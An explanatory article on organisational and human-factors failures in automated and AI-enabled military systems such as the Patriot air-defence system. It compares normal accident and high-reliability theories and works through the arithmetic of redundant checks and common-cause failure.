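# Organisational and human-factors failures in automated and AI-enabled military systems

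## Automated weapons and the people who supervise them

Armed forces have operated highly automated weapons for more than forty years. The best known defend ships, bases or cities against aircraft and missiles. Their crews may have seconds to react, and computers do much of the work of finding and tracking targets and guiding missiles to them. The crews choose the operating mode, watch the displays and authorise or stop shots, while other people train them, write their rules and decide how long they practise. Failures in this human part of the system contributed to some of the worst accidents with automated weapons. Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and the sociology of organisations try to explain these failures. Understanding them has become more important as armed forces add artificial intelligence (AI) to weapons and to the software that picks their targets.

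### From detection to launch

The U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system is an example of an automated weapon that people supervise. The Army fielded it in 1984. According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 18 countries now operate it. A typical battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers.

When an unknown object enters a radar's coverage, it reflects the radar's pulses back as an echo. A typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, during which radio waves travel some 300 metres, so the pulse is much longer than an aircraft and the echo carries almost no detail. Detection therefore gives the operator only a blob at a certain range and bearing. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), a research office of the U.S. Congress, explained in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* that ordinary radar finds objects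 well but describes them badly.

The computer then links successive echoes into a track and classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on the radar's own emissions). Patriot uses one radar for all of this and for guiding the interceptor, according to the U.S. Army field manual *FM 44-100-2*.

The crew then needs to know who the object belongs to. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), which dates from the Second World War. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar, sends a coded radio query towards the object. A transponder on a friendly aircraft recognises the code and replies on a second frequency, and the reply appears on the radar display. In the encrypted military version, the transponder does not reply to queries with an invalid code, so an enemy cannot easily trigger a reply. According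 to the manufacturer RTX, American forces had to move from one encrypted version, Mode 4, to the more secure Mode 5 after the Pentagon stopped issuing Mode 4 keys in 2020.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems query an aircraft's transponder but can identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or it may be a friendly one whose transponder is faulty or switched off, or whose signal is jammed. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had switched off their transponders over enemy territory in Vietnam because they feared the replies would give them away. Where one side controls the air, most aircraft overhead are its own, so an unidentified one picked at random is probably friendly. The office concluded that in such a war a missing reply would probably not justify firing. Mode 5 has the same limitation. *Mark XIIA Identification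 Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes it as a means of identifying friendly platforms that carry a transponder.

To call a track hostile, the crew needs further evidence, such as its behaviour, an intercepted radar emission or word from a higher headquarters. In the early 1990s Patriot batteries could not establish hostile identity by themselves and relied on higher command for it, over data links that a large battle could saturate. When a track remains ambiguous, rules of engagement may require the crew to treat it as friendly until proven hostile, or as hostile until proven friendly. The choice depends partly on whether shooting down a friend or letting an attacker through would do more harm.

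If the track is classified as hostile and is within range, the battery can fire. In the PAC-3 version of Patriot, the missile turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and steers toward what the seeker detects. The operator can still abort while the missile is in the air. Warships follow similar steps, though the first sign of a target may differ. In *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a U.S. Navy training text, the first sign is a radar emission, which the ship's receivers pick up and compare with a stored library.

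### Authorising a shot and stopping one

Patriot has two firing modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it.

Semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, unsure or busy with another track, the target passes in semi-automatic mode, but the system fires a missile at it in automatic mode. An operator who must authorise each shot also has a reason to examine each track and check whether the computer's label fits everything else the crew knows. One who can only veto has to find the track the system has got wrong, among many that it is mostly handling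 well, before the missile launches.

Writers on these weapons call the first arrangement *in the loop* and the second *on the loop*. On-the-loop work is a form of *supervisory control*, in which a machine runs the process and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for spaceflight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it directly. Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and computers on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies his work to air defence. It reproduces a ten-step scale on which the person does everything at step 1 and the computer ignores the person at step 10. Patriot's two modes correspond closely to steps 5 and 6. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step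 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto it.

The case for step 6 is speed. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. A crew that insisted on approving every shot against a mass attack could be overwhelmed.

An operator who is in the loop for the decision to fire may have had no part in the steps before it. An early U.S. Army manual lists a separate choice between automatic and manual identification, so an operator may manually authorise an attack on a track that the computer has labelled. A *decision-support system*, which analyses data and recommends identifications, targets or courses of action to a person who decides, raises the same difficulty. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

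| Arrangement | The machine's part | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | Analyses data and recommends | Decides, and orders any attack | No attack follows |
| Weapon with a person in the loop | Tracks the target and prepares the shot | Authorises the engagement | The weapon holds fire |
| Supervised automatic weapon, with a person on the loop | Selects and engages targets | Monitors, and can stop an engagement | The weapon fires |
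| Autonomous weapon without supervision | Selects and engages targets | Activates the weapon beforehand | The weapon fires |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American directive on the subject, treats supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous weapons because they too can fire without further human action. By this definition, a Patriot system in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, although its design predates modern machine learning by decades.

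These boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. States have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days. A weapon's category also depends on how its owner uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, though the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would reclassify some of what armies now call decision support.

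Automated weapons still have human operators, even though computers are much faster, largely because the systems are brittle. *Brittleness* is a system's tendency to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations that its rules or training data did not cover. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for nuclear war, in which the tolerance for mistakes was very high. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered air, where a computer can far more easily misclassify a track. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the logic was too brittle for use against aircraft. The operator therefore has to step in during the situations the machine handles worst, often after many hours of not having to intervene.

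### Three kinds of failure

**Safeguards that fail together.** *Redundancy* means having more than one component, person or procedure able to do the same job or catch the same error. In an engagement, the classification, the IFF query, the operator and the higher headquarters can each act as a check, but a second check helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) describes *friendly fire*, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, as the end of a chain of errors that correct information could break at any link. It cites a simulation of land combat in which either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect IFF eliminated friendly fire. Real information is imperfect, however, and checks that draw on one source share its errors, an example of what engineers call *common-cause failure*. An early Army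 description of Patriot has its radar doing the work of nine radars in comparable systems, so if it produces a false track, the crew and the headquarters that confirms the target may both see the same false track.

**Automation can leave operators with a job they are unprepared for.** Designers often automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Hawley and colleagues describe how this can place unreasonable demands on operators. They may have too much work or too little, and even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The remaining tasks may also be too disconnected for operators to understand what the system is doing. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's commander at Fort Bliss, complained of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators may show *automation bias*, which is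 relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. They may also show *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting correct automated advice in favour of human judgment. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require of the crew.

Organisations can lose control of how their units use a system. A headquarters approves a weapon for certain targets, modes and crews. Units then adapt its use to their circumstances, a success raises everyone's confidence, and training time shrinks. After some years, units are using the weapon in ways nobody has approved. For example, the Army fielded Patriot with guidance against using its automatic mode, but later came to rely on that mode.

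One kind of failure can cause another. When an army shortens training, the human check on the weapon becomes weaker, and a commander who still relies on that check has less protection than the procedures are supposed to provide.

### Human error and hindsight

Inquiries that attribute an accident to "human error" and go no further are usually correct, but they give little help in preventing the next one. In its review of friendly-fire incidents, the Office of Technology Assessment attributed very few to mechanical malfunction alone; in almost all of them, people had made deliberate but mistaken decisions. Because human error is found in nearly every accident, identifying it does not show how one accident differs from another.

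Hawley and colleagues argue that automation moves human error to a different level, where the consequences can be larger. An operator may take a wrong action because a designer chose a confusing display, or because a commander selected a mode without knowing what it would do. Hawley adds that specialists are good at predicting which kinds of error will happen, but bad at predicting when or how often. If the equipment and training make a certain error likely, the next operator is liable to make it too, and reprimanding the first does not reduce that risk.

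An inquiry can hold a person accountable for an act and still ask why it made sense to them at the time. The U.S. Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care, and that duty would be meaningless if every act were attributed entirely to design and training. But an inquiry goes wrong when it treats a finding that someone was responsible as an explanation of why they acted as they did.

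*Hindsight bias* makes this easy to do. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it. Afterwards the warning that mattered stands out, but the crew received it among many other signals. Hawley sees "an obvious example" in an Army board's finding about one of Patriot's accidents in 2003. The board held that an officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley's essay does not give the evidence behind the board's conclusion, so it is hard to judge from the essay whether the finding shows hindsight bias.

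The same bias can make earlier warnings seem more accurate than they were. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 about the risks of automated air defence, and an Army investigator who read it after the 2003 accidents said that it had predicted everything. Hawley wrote the draft before the accidents, which is good evidence of foresight, but a reader who knows the outcome will notice the passages that match it and may overlook those that do not.

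### The evidence and its gaps

This section draws on several kinds of evidence, all of them partial. Sociologists have built theories of accidents and watched crews at work. Other researchers model safeguards mathematically or study archives, and psychologists run experiments. Military boards investigate accidents, journalists report from current wars, and governments publish rules.

Friendly-fire rates are difficult to measure. The Office of Technology Assessment found reliable estimates for only a few cases, and in each of them the rate was far above the 2 per cent that military writers usually quoted. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. Part of that apparent increase came from better detection. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could tell afterwards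 who had fired. The rate also depends on what the deaths are compared with, since the same 35 deaths equal well under 1 per cent of the 20,000 or more enemy dead. These figures cover friendly fire from all types of weapon. Known accidents with highly automated weapons are much rarer, too rare to yield a dependable rate.

Part of the record is secret. Senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investigators often belong to the service whose equipment, training and commanders are in question, which gives them access that outsiders lack but also an interest in the result. Even Hawley, a severe critic of the Army's handling of Patriot, wrote as an Army employee. Most of the public documents are American, with exceptions such as the National Audit Office's *Combat Identification*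 (2002), on how British forces tell friend from foe. Readers can infer little from this record about armed forces that train their crews differently or publish nothing about their accidents.

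## Two theories of organisational safety and the field studies behind them

Sociologists have explained accidents with automated weapons mainly through two theories that were first developed in other fields. Charles Perrow studied accidents, above all one at a nuclear power station, and concluded that certain systems will eventually fail however carefully people run them. A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work every day with few serious accidents, to find out how they managed it. If Perrow is right about a weapon system, a better crew could at most have postponed the accident, whereas if the Berkeley group is right, investigators should ask which good practices the unit lacked or had let slip.

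### Perrow's argument

In 1979 Perrow wrote a position paper on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them. Together the four produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

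Perrow's general argument, published as *Normal Accidents* in 1984, starts from the premise that equipment, procedures and operators all fail at times. Engineers therefore add back-ups, buffers and alarms, which usually work. Occasionally, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated. The combination can get past the safeguards and leave the operators unable to tell what is happening.

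Failures combine like this more readily in systems with what Perrow calls *interactive complexity*. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can affect earlier stages as well as later ones. Other signs of complexity are parts that serve several functions, controls that affect one another, and instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly. A Patriot battery seems interactively complex, since it has a single radar and its crew depends on the computer's interpretation of the echoes.

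*Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to correct an error. People cannot pause the process or reorder its steps, and they can use only the substitutes that designers built in. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand why it is failing and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since there is usually time to replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A *normal accident*, which Perrow also calls a system accident, needs both complexity and tight coupling. In his chart of industries, Perrow places nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early warning among the systems that have both.

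Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of organisation. A tightly coupled process, which is fast and rigid, needs central control because there is no time for debate and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But when small faults combine unexpectedly in a complex system, the operators close to them need discretion, because only they can work out what is happening. In air defence, a higher headquarters may know which friendly aircraft are nearby, while only the console crew may notice that a track is behaving oddly. In a short engagement, they have little chance to put these facts together. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time, and saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

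This is why Perrow considers some accidents unavoidable. Small failures will always occur, and they can combine in more ways than anyone can foresee. When they combine in an unforeseen way, a tightly coupled process moves too fast for operators to diagnose the problem. Extra safeguards add parts that can also interact. Care and training reduce the number of small failures, and so presumably make accidents less frequent, but they cannot eliminate accidents entirely. "Normal" therefore means inherent in the system, and a normal accident may be very rare. If a normal accident could kill hundreds of people, Perrow would abandon the technology, scale it back sharply, or redesign it so that its parts interact more simply and failures spread less easily.

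The theory covers fewer accidents than its name suggests. According to Perrow, most accidents, even in dangerous systems, come from preventable component failures. These accidents persist because of pressure to produce, because investigators have an interest in blaming operators, and because the public bears much of the cost. He does not count the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, since designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes.

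### Watching organisations that rarely fail

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts started out sympathetic to Perrow's idea of normal accidents, which they wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) seemed well grounded in both experience and theory. But they were puzzled by a small group of organisations that performed complex, dangerous tasks daily and apparently avoided serious accidents. They studied three: the power grid of the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, American air traffic control, and flight operations on U.S. Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers came to use the term *high-reliability organisation* for one that runs a hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest.

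For the carrier research, team members spent considerable time aboard the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains in all, observing the crews and talking to sailors of every rank. They followed the ships from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier, the *Theodore Roosevelt*. Such fieldwork can reveal how people actually do a job, including habits so familiar that nobody has written them down, but it yields few numbers. The team got most of its numbers from the Navy.

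Rochlin and colleagues came to believe that high crew turnover helped safety on aircraft carriers, even though carriers look badly set up for safety by ordinary standards. The crew is young and largely inexperienced, nearly all of it changes within about forty months, and half of the officers leave each year. No one aboard knows every task, and the manuals explain single jobs in detail but rarely how they fit together. Because new people keep arriving, training never stops, and all but the most junior teach others while still learning themselves. Newcomers also question habits that the old hands defend, which makes complacency less likely. When the Navy cut one ship's work-up, the training period before deployment, by two weeks to save money, the team saw a visible increase in the risks to crew and equipment.

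The researchers had expected a steep military hierarchy and found that it relaxed during flight operations. Events can move too quickly for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt operations on seeing a danger. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulate one who was right. Officers plan the next day's flying mostly by argument and negotiation between units, and a senior officer gives a direct order only in the rare case of a deadlock.

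The team's other main finding was the use of overlapping checks, and the arresting gear is the best example. The cables that stop a landing aircraft depend on four engines, which must be set for each aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull out the tailhook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen for anything out of place. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced sailors guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven errors that serious in twenty years, and the team put the rate at about one in a million. The Navy did not record errors that someone caught in time,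 so there is no figure for how often the cross-checks saved an aircraft.

Carrier crews also passed on lessons from past mistakes. The research team called the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors" because they ruled out actions that had once ended badly. Sailors who moved between ships shared other lessons through stories.

Air traffic control and the power grid were less extreme. Controllers keep aircraft five miles apart, which is a cautious margin. Both organisations also rely on careful selection, long experience and stable teams, unlike the carriers with their high turnover. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) summarises the group's later findings. Managers in air traffic control kept up constant, overlapping oversight in busy periods. On flight decks, informal networks that were not on any organisation chart became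 active when something unexpected happened. The group's answer to Perrow's dilemma about control was that the formal hierarchy stayed in place while authority over an urgent problem moved to whoever was closest to it or knew most about it.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two organisational researchers, later condensed this work into five principles for managers. The online essay *High reliability organizations* explains them with examples, mostly from civilian life:

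- **Preoccupation with failure.** People treat small anomalies and near misses as warnings, and managers are willing to hear bad news.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People do not file an odd event under a familiar, harmless heading, as NASA managers did when foam struck the shuttle *Columbia* at lift-off.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** Senior people know what is happening in the day-to-day work.
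- **Commitment to resilience.** The organisation keeps enough spare tools, skills and routes to carry on after something breaks.
- **Deference to expertise.** The person who knows the problem best decides, whatever their rank.

The essay also notes that the five leave out redundancy, training and leaders who put safety first, to which other writers on reliability give great weight. High-reliability theory is thus a set of overlapping but different lists, which makes it harder to say when an organisation has failed to follow it.

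### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

For some years each side argued largely from its own examples. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to one case, American nuclear weapons, using formerly classified archives. The arsenal's public record seemed to support the reliability school. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and the forces that handle them have strict discipline and leaders with strong reasons to fear a mistake.

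Sagan took care to present high-reliability theory fairly. In Sagan's account, its proponents hold that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". Their prescriptions include leaders who make safety a priority, several independent channels for decisions, authority close to the danger, a strong culture with constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses. Sagan then examined accidents and close calls in the archives, including false warnings of attack, and asked which theory explained them better. According to Perrow's summary, high-reliability theory explained them less well.

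*Limits of safety*, a conference abstract of the research, lists three conditions that severely limit safety. The first is that added safety devices often create hidden ways for several things to fail together. The second is tight coupling, which spreads one failure quickly to other systems. The third, parochial interests that restrict learning, was largely Sagan's own addition to the theory. Units within the nuclear forces had their own reasons to play down a close call, and sometimes drew lessons that made matters worse. Perrow adopted this point, along with Sagan's emphasis on the limits of what people in such organisations can know and work out.

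Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that a collection of near misses fits either theory, since it may show how lucky the country was or how well its defences held. The objection is fair for the near misses themselves but weaker against Sagan's findings about their aftermath. High-reliability theory predicts that an organisation will study a close call and improve, whereas Sagan describes organisations that often failed to do so. Even so, "severe limits" is a more modest conclusion than Perrow's. An organisation that learns badly will have more accidents than necessary, but it does not follow that one that learned well would still have accidents.

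### Whether anything could refute Perrow

Years without an accident cannot disprove a theory that predicts one eventually but doesn't say when. One possible test is whether the industries that Perrow's chart classes as both complex and tightly coupled have the most system accidents. But Perrow conceded in the book that the chart might be circular, because he may have placed some industries using a rough idea of how often they had accidents, when he should have used a separate study of their design.

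Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow's chart predicts accident rates badly. It places commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, although both have very good safety records, and it places mining low, although mining has killed many people. Their chemical plant example doesn't work, because they count chemical plants as part of manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, when he treats them separately as complex systems. Perrow also has a reply on mining, which is that his theory concerns the kind of accident a system has, and mines suffer mostly from ordinary component failures. The reply is consistent, but it means that counting accidents, the easiest test, can't be used to test the theory.

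It also makes much depend on how Perrow classifies accidents, and the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan show how hard that can be. In 2011 Perrow wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that normal accidents would inevitably produce the kind of cascading disaster seen there. By December 2012, in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he had decided that Fukushima was not a normal accident. The plant's owner had just admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Changing his mind on new evidence was reasonable, and it shows that the category does exclude some accidents. But investigators who look hard enough at any large organisation will probably find an ignored warning, so if a normal accident requires that "everyone tries very hard to play safe", there may be almost none.

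The theory is easier to test when researchers measure complexity and coupling from the design before they look at the accident record. Perrow says that one study of chemical plants and refineries did this, and that its results supported the theory.

Critics have also disputed Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable". Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system, and that spacecraft designers choose very loose coupling even though Perrow's chart lists space missions as tightly coupled. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports the related criticism that the book attributes too much to technology and too little to social life. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) concedes that difficult structural changes can make such systems less vulnerable, for example by breaking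 them into units with monitored links. But according to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow still maintained in a 2009 exchange that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

The claim that survives is that good practice will not make a particular design wholly safe as long as it stays complex and tightly coupled. The engineers' reply is harder to apply to air defence, because the speed of an incoming ballistic missile limits the time a crew has to respond, and redesigning the control station will not slow the missile down. Designers have more freedom against slower aircraft, where a system could allow its crew extra time.

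### Whether the carriers prove anything

The Berkeley group chose organisations because they had good records, which is a weak basis for saying what caused the records. Badly run organisations may also train constantly and cross-check everything, and nobody can tell which habits make the difference without studying some of them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the chosen organisations were even special. Roberts had proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Nearly every organisation still in business would pass this test, because one can imagine a catastrophe at almost any second of hazardous work. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same time, and they say that carrier landings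 have a relatively high rate.

The most useful outside evidence comes from Bourrier's field studies of nuclear plants in the early 1990s. One American plant had a planning centre of almost a hundred people, which stood between the operators and the maintenance crews and prevented most quarrels. Another had a planning staff of 37 and let the two departments argue directly. A French plant had little shared culture, and its managers recognised the workers' skill only tacitly, by leaving gaps in the procedures for them to fill. It too had an impressive safety record, so an organisation can be safe without some of the traits on the list. Bourrier's cases do not settle whether the traits help the organisations that have them.

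The carrier researchers called their conclusions preliminary and did not claim to be comprehensive. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same tradition, concedes that the original studies covered only parts of larger organisations, and not necessarily typical parts. The carrier study also contains some comparisons of the kind its critics want. The ship with the shortened work-up ran higher risks, and the first crew of the new carrier could not position aircraft on its deck effectively. Less practice went with worse performance in both cases, as the theory predicts. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from two ships and rests on the impressions of observers who already thought practice was important.

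High-reliability theory has its own circularity. APSF (2003), an American newsletter on patient safety, discusses a U.S. submarine whose sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. The newsletter concludes that the boat went from a high-reliability organisation to a low-reliability one within hours. A good culture may well be that fragile, but if an organisation loses the label as soon as it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory. The label has to be based on practices that can be checked before an accident happens.

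Perrow complains that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at a plant that blew up, but nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and did not blow up. This mirrors the complaint about the carrier studies, since studies of success and of failure each leave out half of the comparison. The public record on automated weapons also consists mostly of failures.

### Flight decks in peace and war

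Constant training and cross-checks may explain the carriers' record, but the researchers observed carriers in peacetime. Leveson and colleagues argue that this made it unusually easy to put safety first. The flights were for training, so a captain could delay or cancel them in bad weather with few consequences. Being able to delay flights also gave the crew slack, which made deck operations less tightly coupled than they looked. In war the carrier is part of a larger plan, and speed may matter more than the safety of the aircraft or even the ship.

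The carrier researchers had partly anticipated this. They wrote that flight operations showed the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of all the activities they studied, and that in wartime the balance shifts and the Navy must accept certain risks to get units where it needs them. They could not show how well the practices hold up after that shift. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and in combat and found none. They offer two incidents as signs that combat degrades performance, but one of them, the grounding of the *Enterprise* on a rock off San Diego, happened during an exercise. Rochlin and colleagues thought the exercise may have been partly responsible, because it combined two exercises that were usually separate. That points to overload, which can also occur in peacetime.

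The sailor's power to stop flight operations carries over to weapons even less well. As both critical papers observe, it works because a junior sailor can only abort. Aborting a landing over an empty sea is almost always safe, so the decision needs no wider knowledge. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may climb into the path of another aircraft. An air-defence operator who holds fire is more like the pilot than the sailor. Holding fire is safe if the track is a friendly aircraft, but if it is a missile, people on the ground may die. Telling every soldier to speak up does not give them an action that is always safe.

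Rochlin, one of the three carrier researchers, reached a gloomier view of combat after an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, distinguishes management, in which people accept that they do not fully understand the situation and adjust as they go, from control, in which they compare incoming data with a model and correct any departure from it. Control works only if the model covers every case that matters. Rochlin thought that new electronics were tempting commanders to replace management with control from the centre. The electronics also tied units more closely together, which made misunderstandings harder to contain. This is close to Perrow's argument, although Rochlin helped found the rival school. His analysis suggests that flight decks and combat information centres may be different kinds of organisation,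 even within one navy.

### What an inquiry should find

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* describes how each theory would explain an accident involving military software, then argues for a third explanation based on how contractors develop the software. Normal accident theory would attribute the accident to novel interactions between parts of the system, while high-reliability theory would attribute it to operators who lacked the training to manage the software or let a mistake escalate. The table extends these two explanations to automated weapons in general.

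| What investigators examine | Expected on normal accident theory | Expected on high-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the accident | Several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw | Someone makes a mistake that a well-run unit would have caught |
| The crew | Competent people follow their training and the displays mislead them | People lack practice, or do not challenge what they see |
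| Earlier warnings | Few that anyone could have recognised at the time | Near misses or complaints that the organisation did not act on |
| Time available | Too little for any crew to diagnose the problem | Enough for a well-prepared crew |
| Other units with the same weapon | Good practice does not remove the risk | Units with better practices have fewer accidents |
| Evidence against the theory | One known fault, left uncorrected, explains the accident | A unit with the recommended practices in place has the accident anyway |

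Real accidents rarely fit only one theory because, as Ding notes, the conditions described in each are often present together. A crew can lack practice and also face a combination of faults that would have baffled anyone. Perrow praises Scott Snook's study of how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq because it links the errors of individuals, the workings of groups and the structure of the whole operation. Investigators can still try to separate the causes by asking whether a fully trained crew, with the same displays and the same amount of time, would have had a fair chance of stopping the shot. A simulator could help them answer that.

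Neither column fits an accident in which every part works and every person does the job correctly. Leveson and colleagues think that both theories pay too much attention to failed components, and cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. As its specification required, the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines. The craft was unsafe even though its legs and software were reliable, so an investigator looking only for broken parts would have found none. A weapon that fires on a friendly aircraft exactly as its classification rules direct would be an accident of the same type.

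The most informative line in the table is the comparison with other units, which inquiries seldom make. Hawley judged that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations. This would explain their accidents only if units closer to that standard had done better with the same equipment.

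## Why extra checks can fail together

The carrier researchers credited overlapping checks with preventing accidents, while Sagan thought added safeguards could help cause them. Both can be right, because the value of a second check depends on how likely it is to fail when the first does.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an operator who reviews the computer's classifications misses 1 error in 100, and a second check also misses 1 in 100. If the second check's misses are unrelated to the operator's, it misses 1 in 100 of the errors the operator missed, so together they miss 1 in 10,000.

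Suppose two checks each fail in 1 case in 100, and a tenth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, such as a radar that feeds both the same false track. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause defeats both checks in 1 case in 1,000. Each check also fails independently in 9 cases in 1,000, and these failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081, of cases. Both checks therefore fail in 0.001 + 0.000081 of cases, or about 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times the rate of 1 in 10,000 for independent checks.

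A third check of the same kind hardly helps. It removes most of the remaining independent failures, but the shared cause defeats it too, so the failure rate only falls to 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 999. A third check that shares no causes with the others would cut the rate to about 1 in 92,500. An organisation therefore gains much more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another copy of an existing one, and using two copies of the same AI model to check the same thing would be a poor choice.

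Checkers can also become less careful when they know someone else is checking the same track. If the second checker relaxes because a colleague has already approved the track, and misses half of the errors that arrive, together they miss 0.01 × 0.5 of all errors, or 1 in 200. If the first checker also relaxes, expecting the second to catch any mistake, and misses 2 errors in 100, together they miss 1 in 100, the same as one careful person.

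| Arrangement | Errors that get past every check |
|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent checks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two checks that share a tenth of their failures | About 1 in 925 |
| Three checks that share a tenth of their failures | About 1 in 999 |
| Two checks, where the second misses half of what reaches it | 1 in 200 |

In these examples an error does harm only if every check misses it. But warning sensors are often set up so that any one of them can raise the alarm. Suppose a sensor gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100 and misses 1 attack in 100. Alone it produces three or four false alarms a year. Adding a second, independent sensor that can also trigger the alarm cuts missed attacks to 1 in 10,000 but roughly doubles the false alarms, to about seven a year. If both sensors must agree, a false alarm comes only about once in 27 years, but the system misses about 1 attack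 in 50. Three sensors, any two of which must agree, give fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks than one sensor, as long as they are independent.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. His argument has three parts, which apply well beyond guards.

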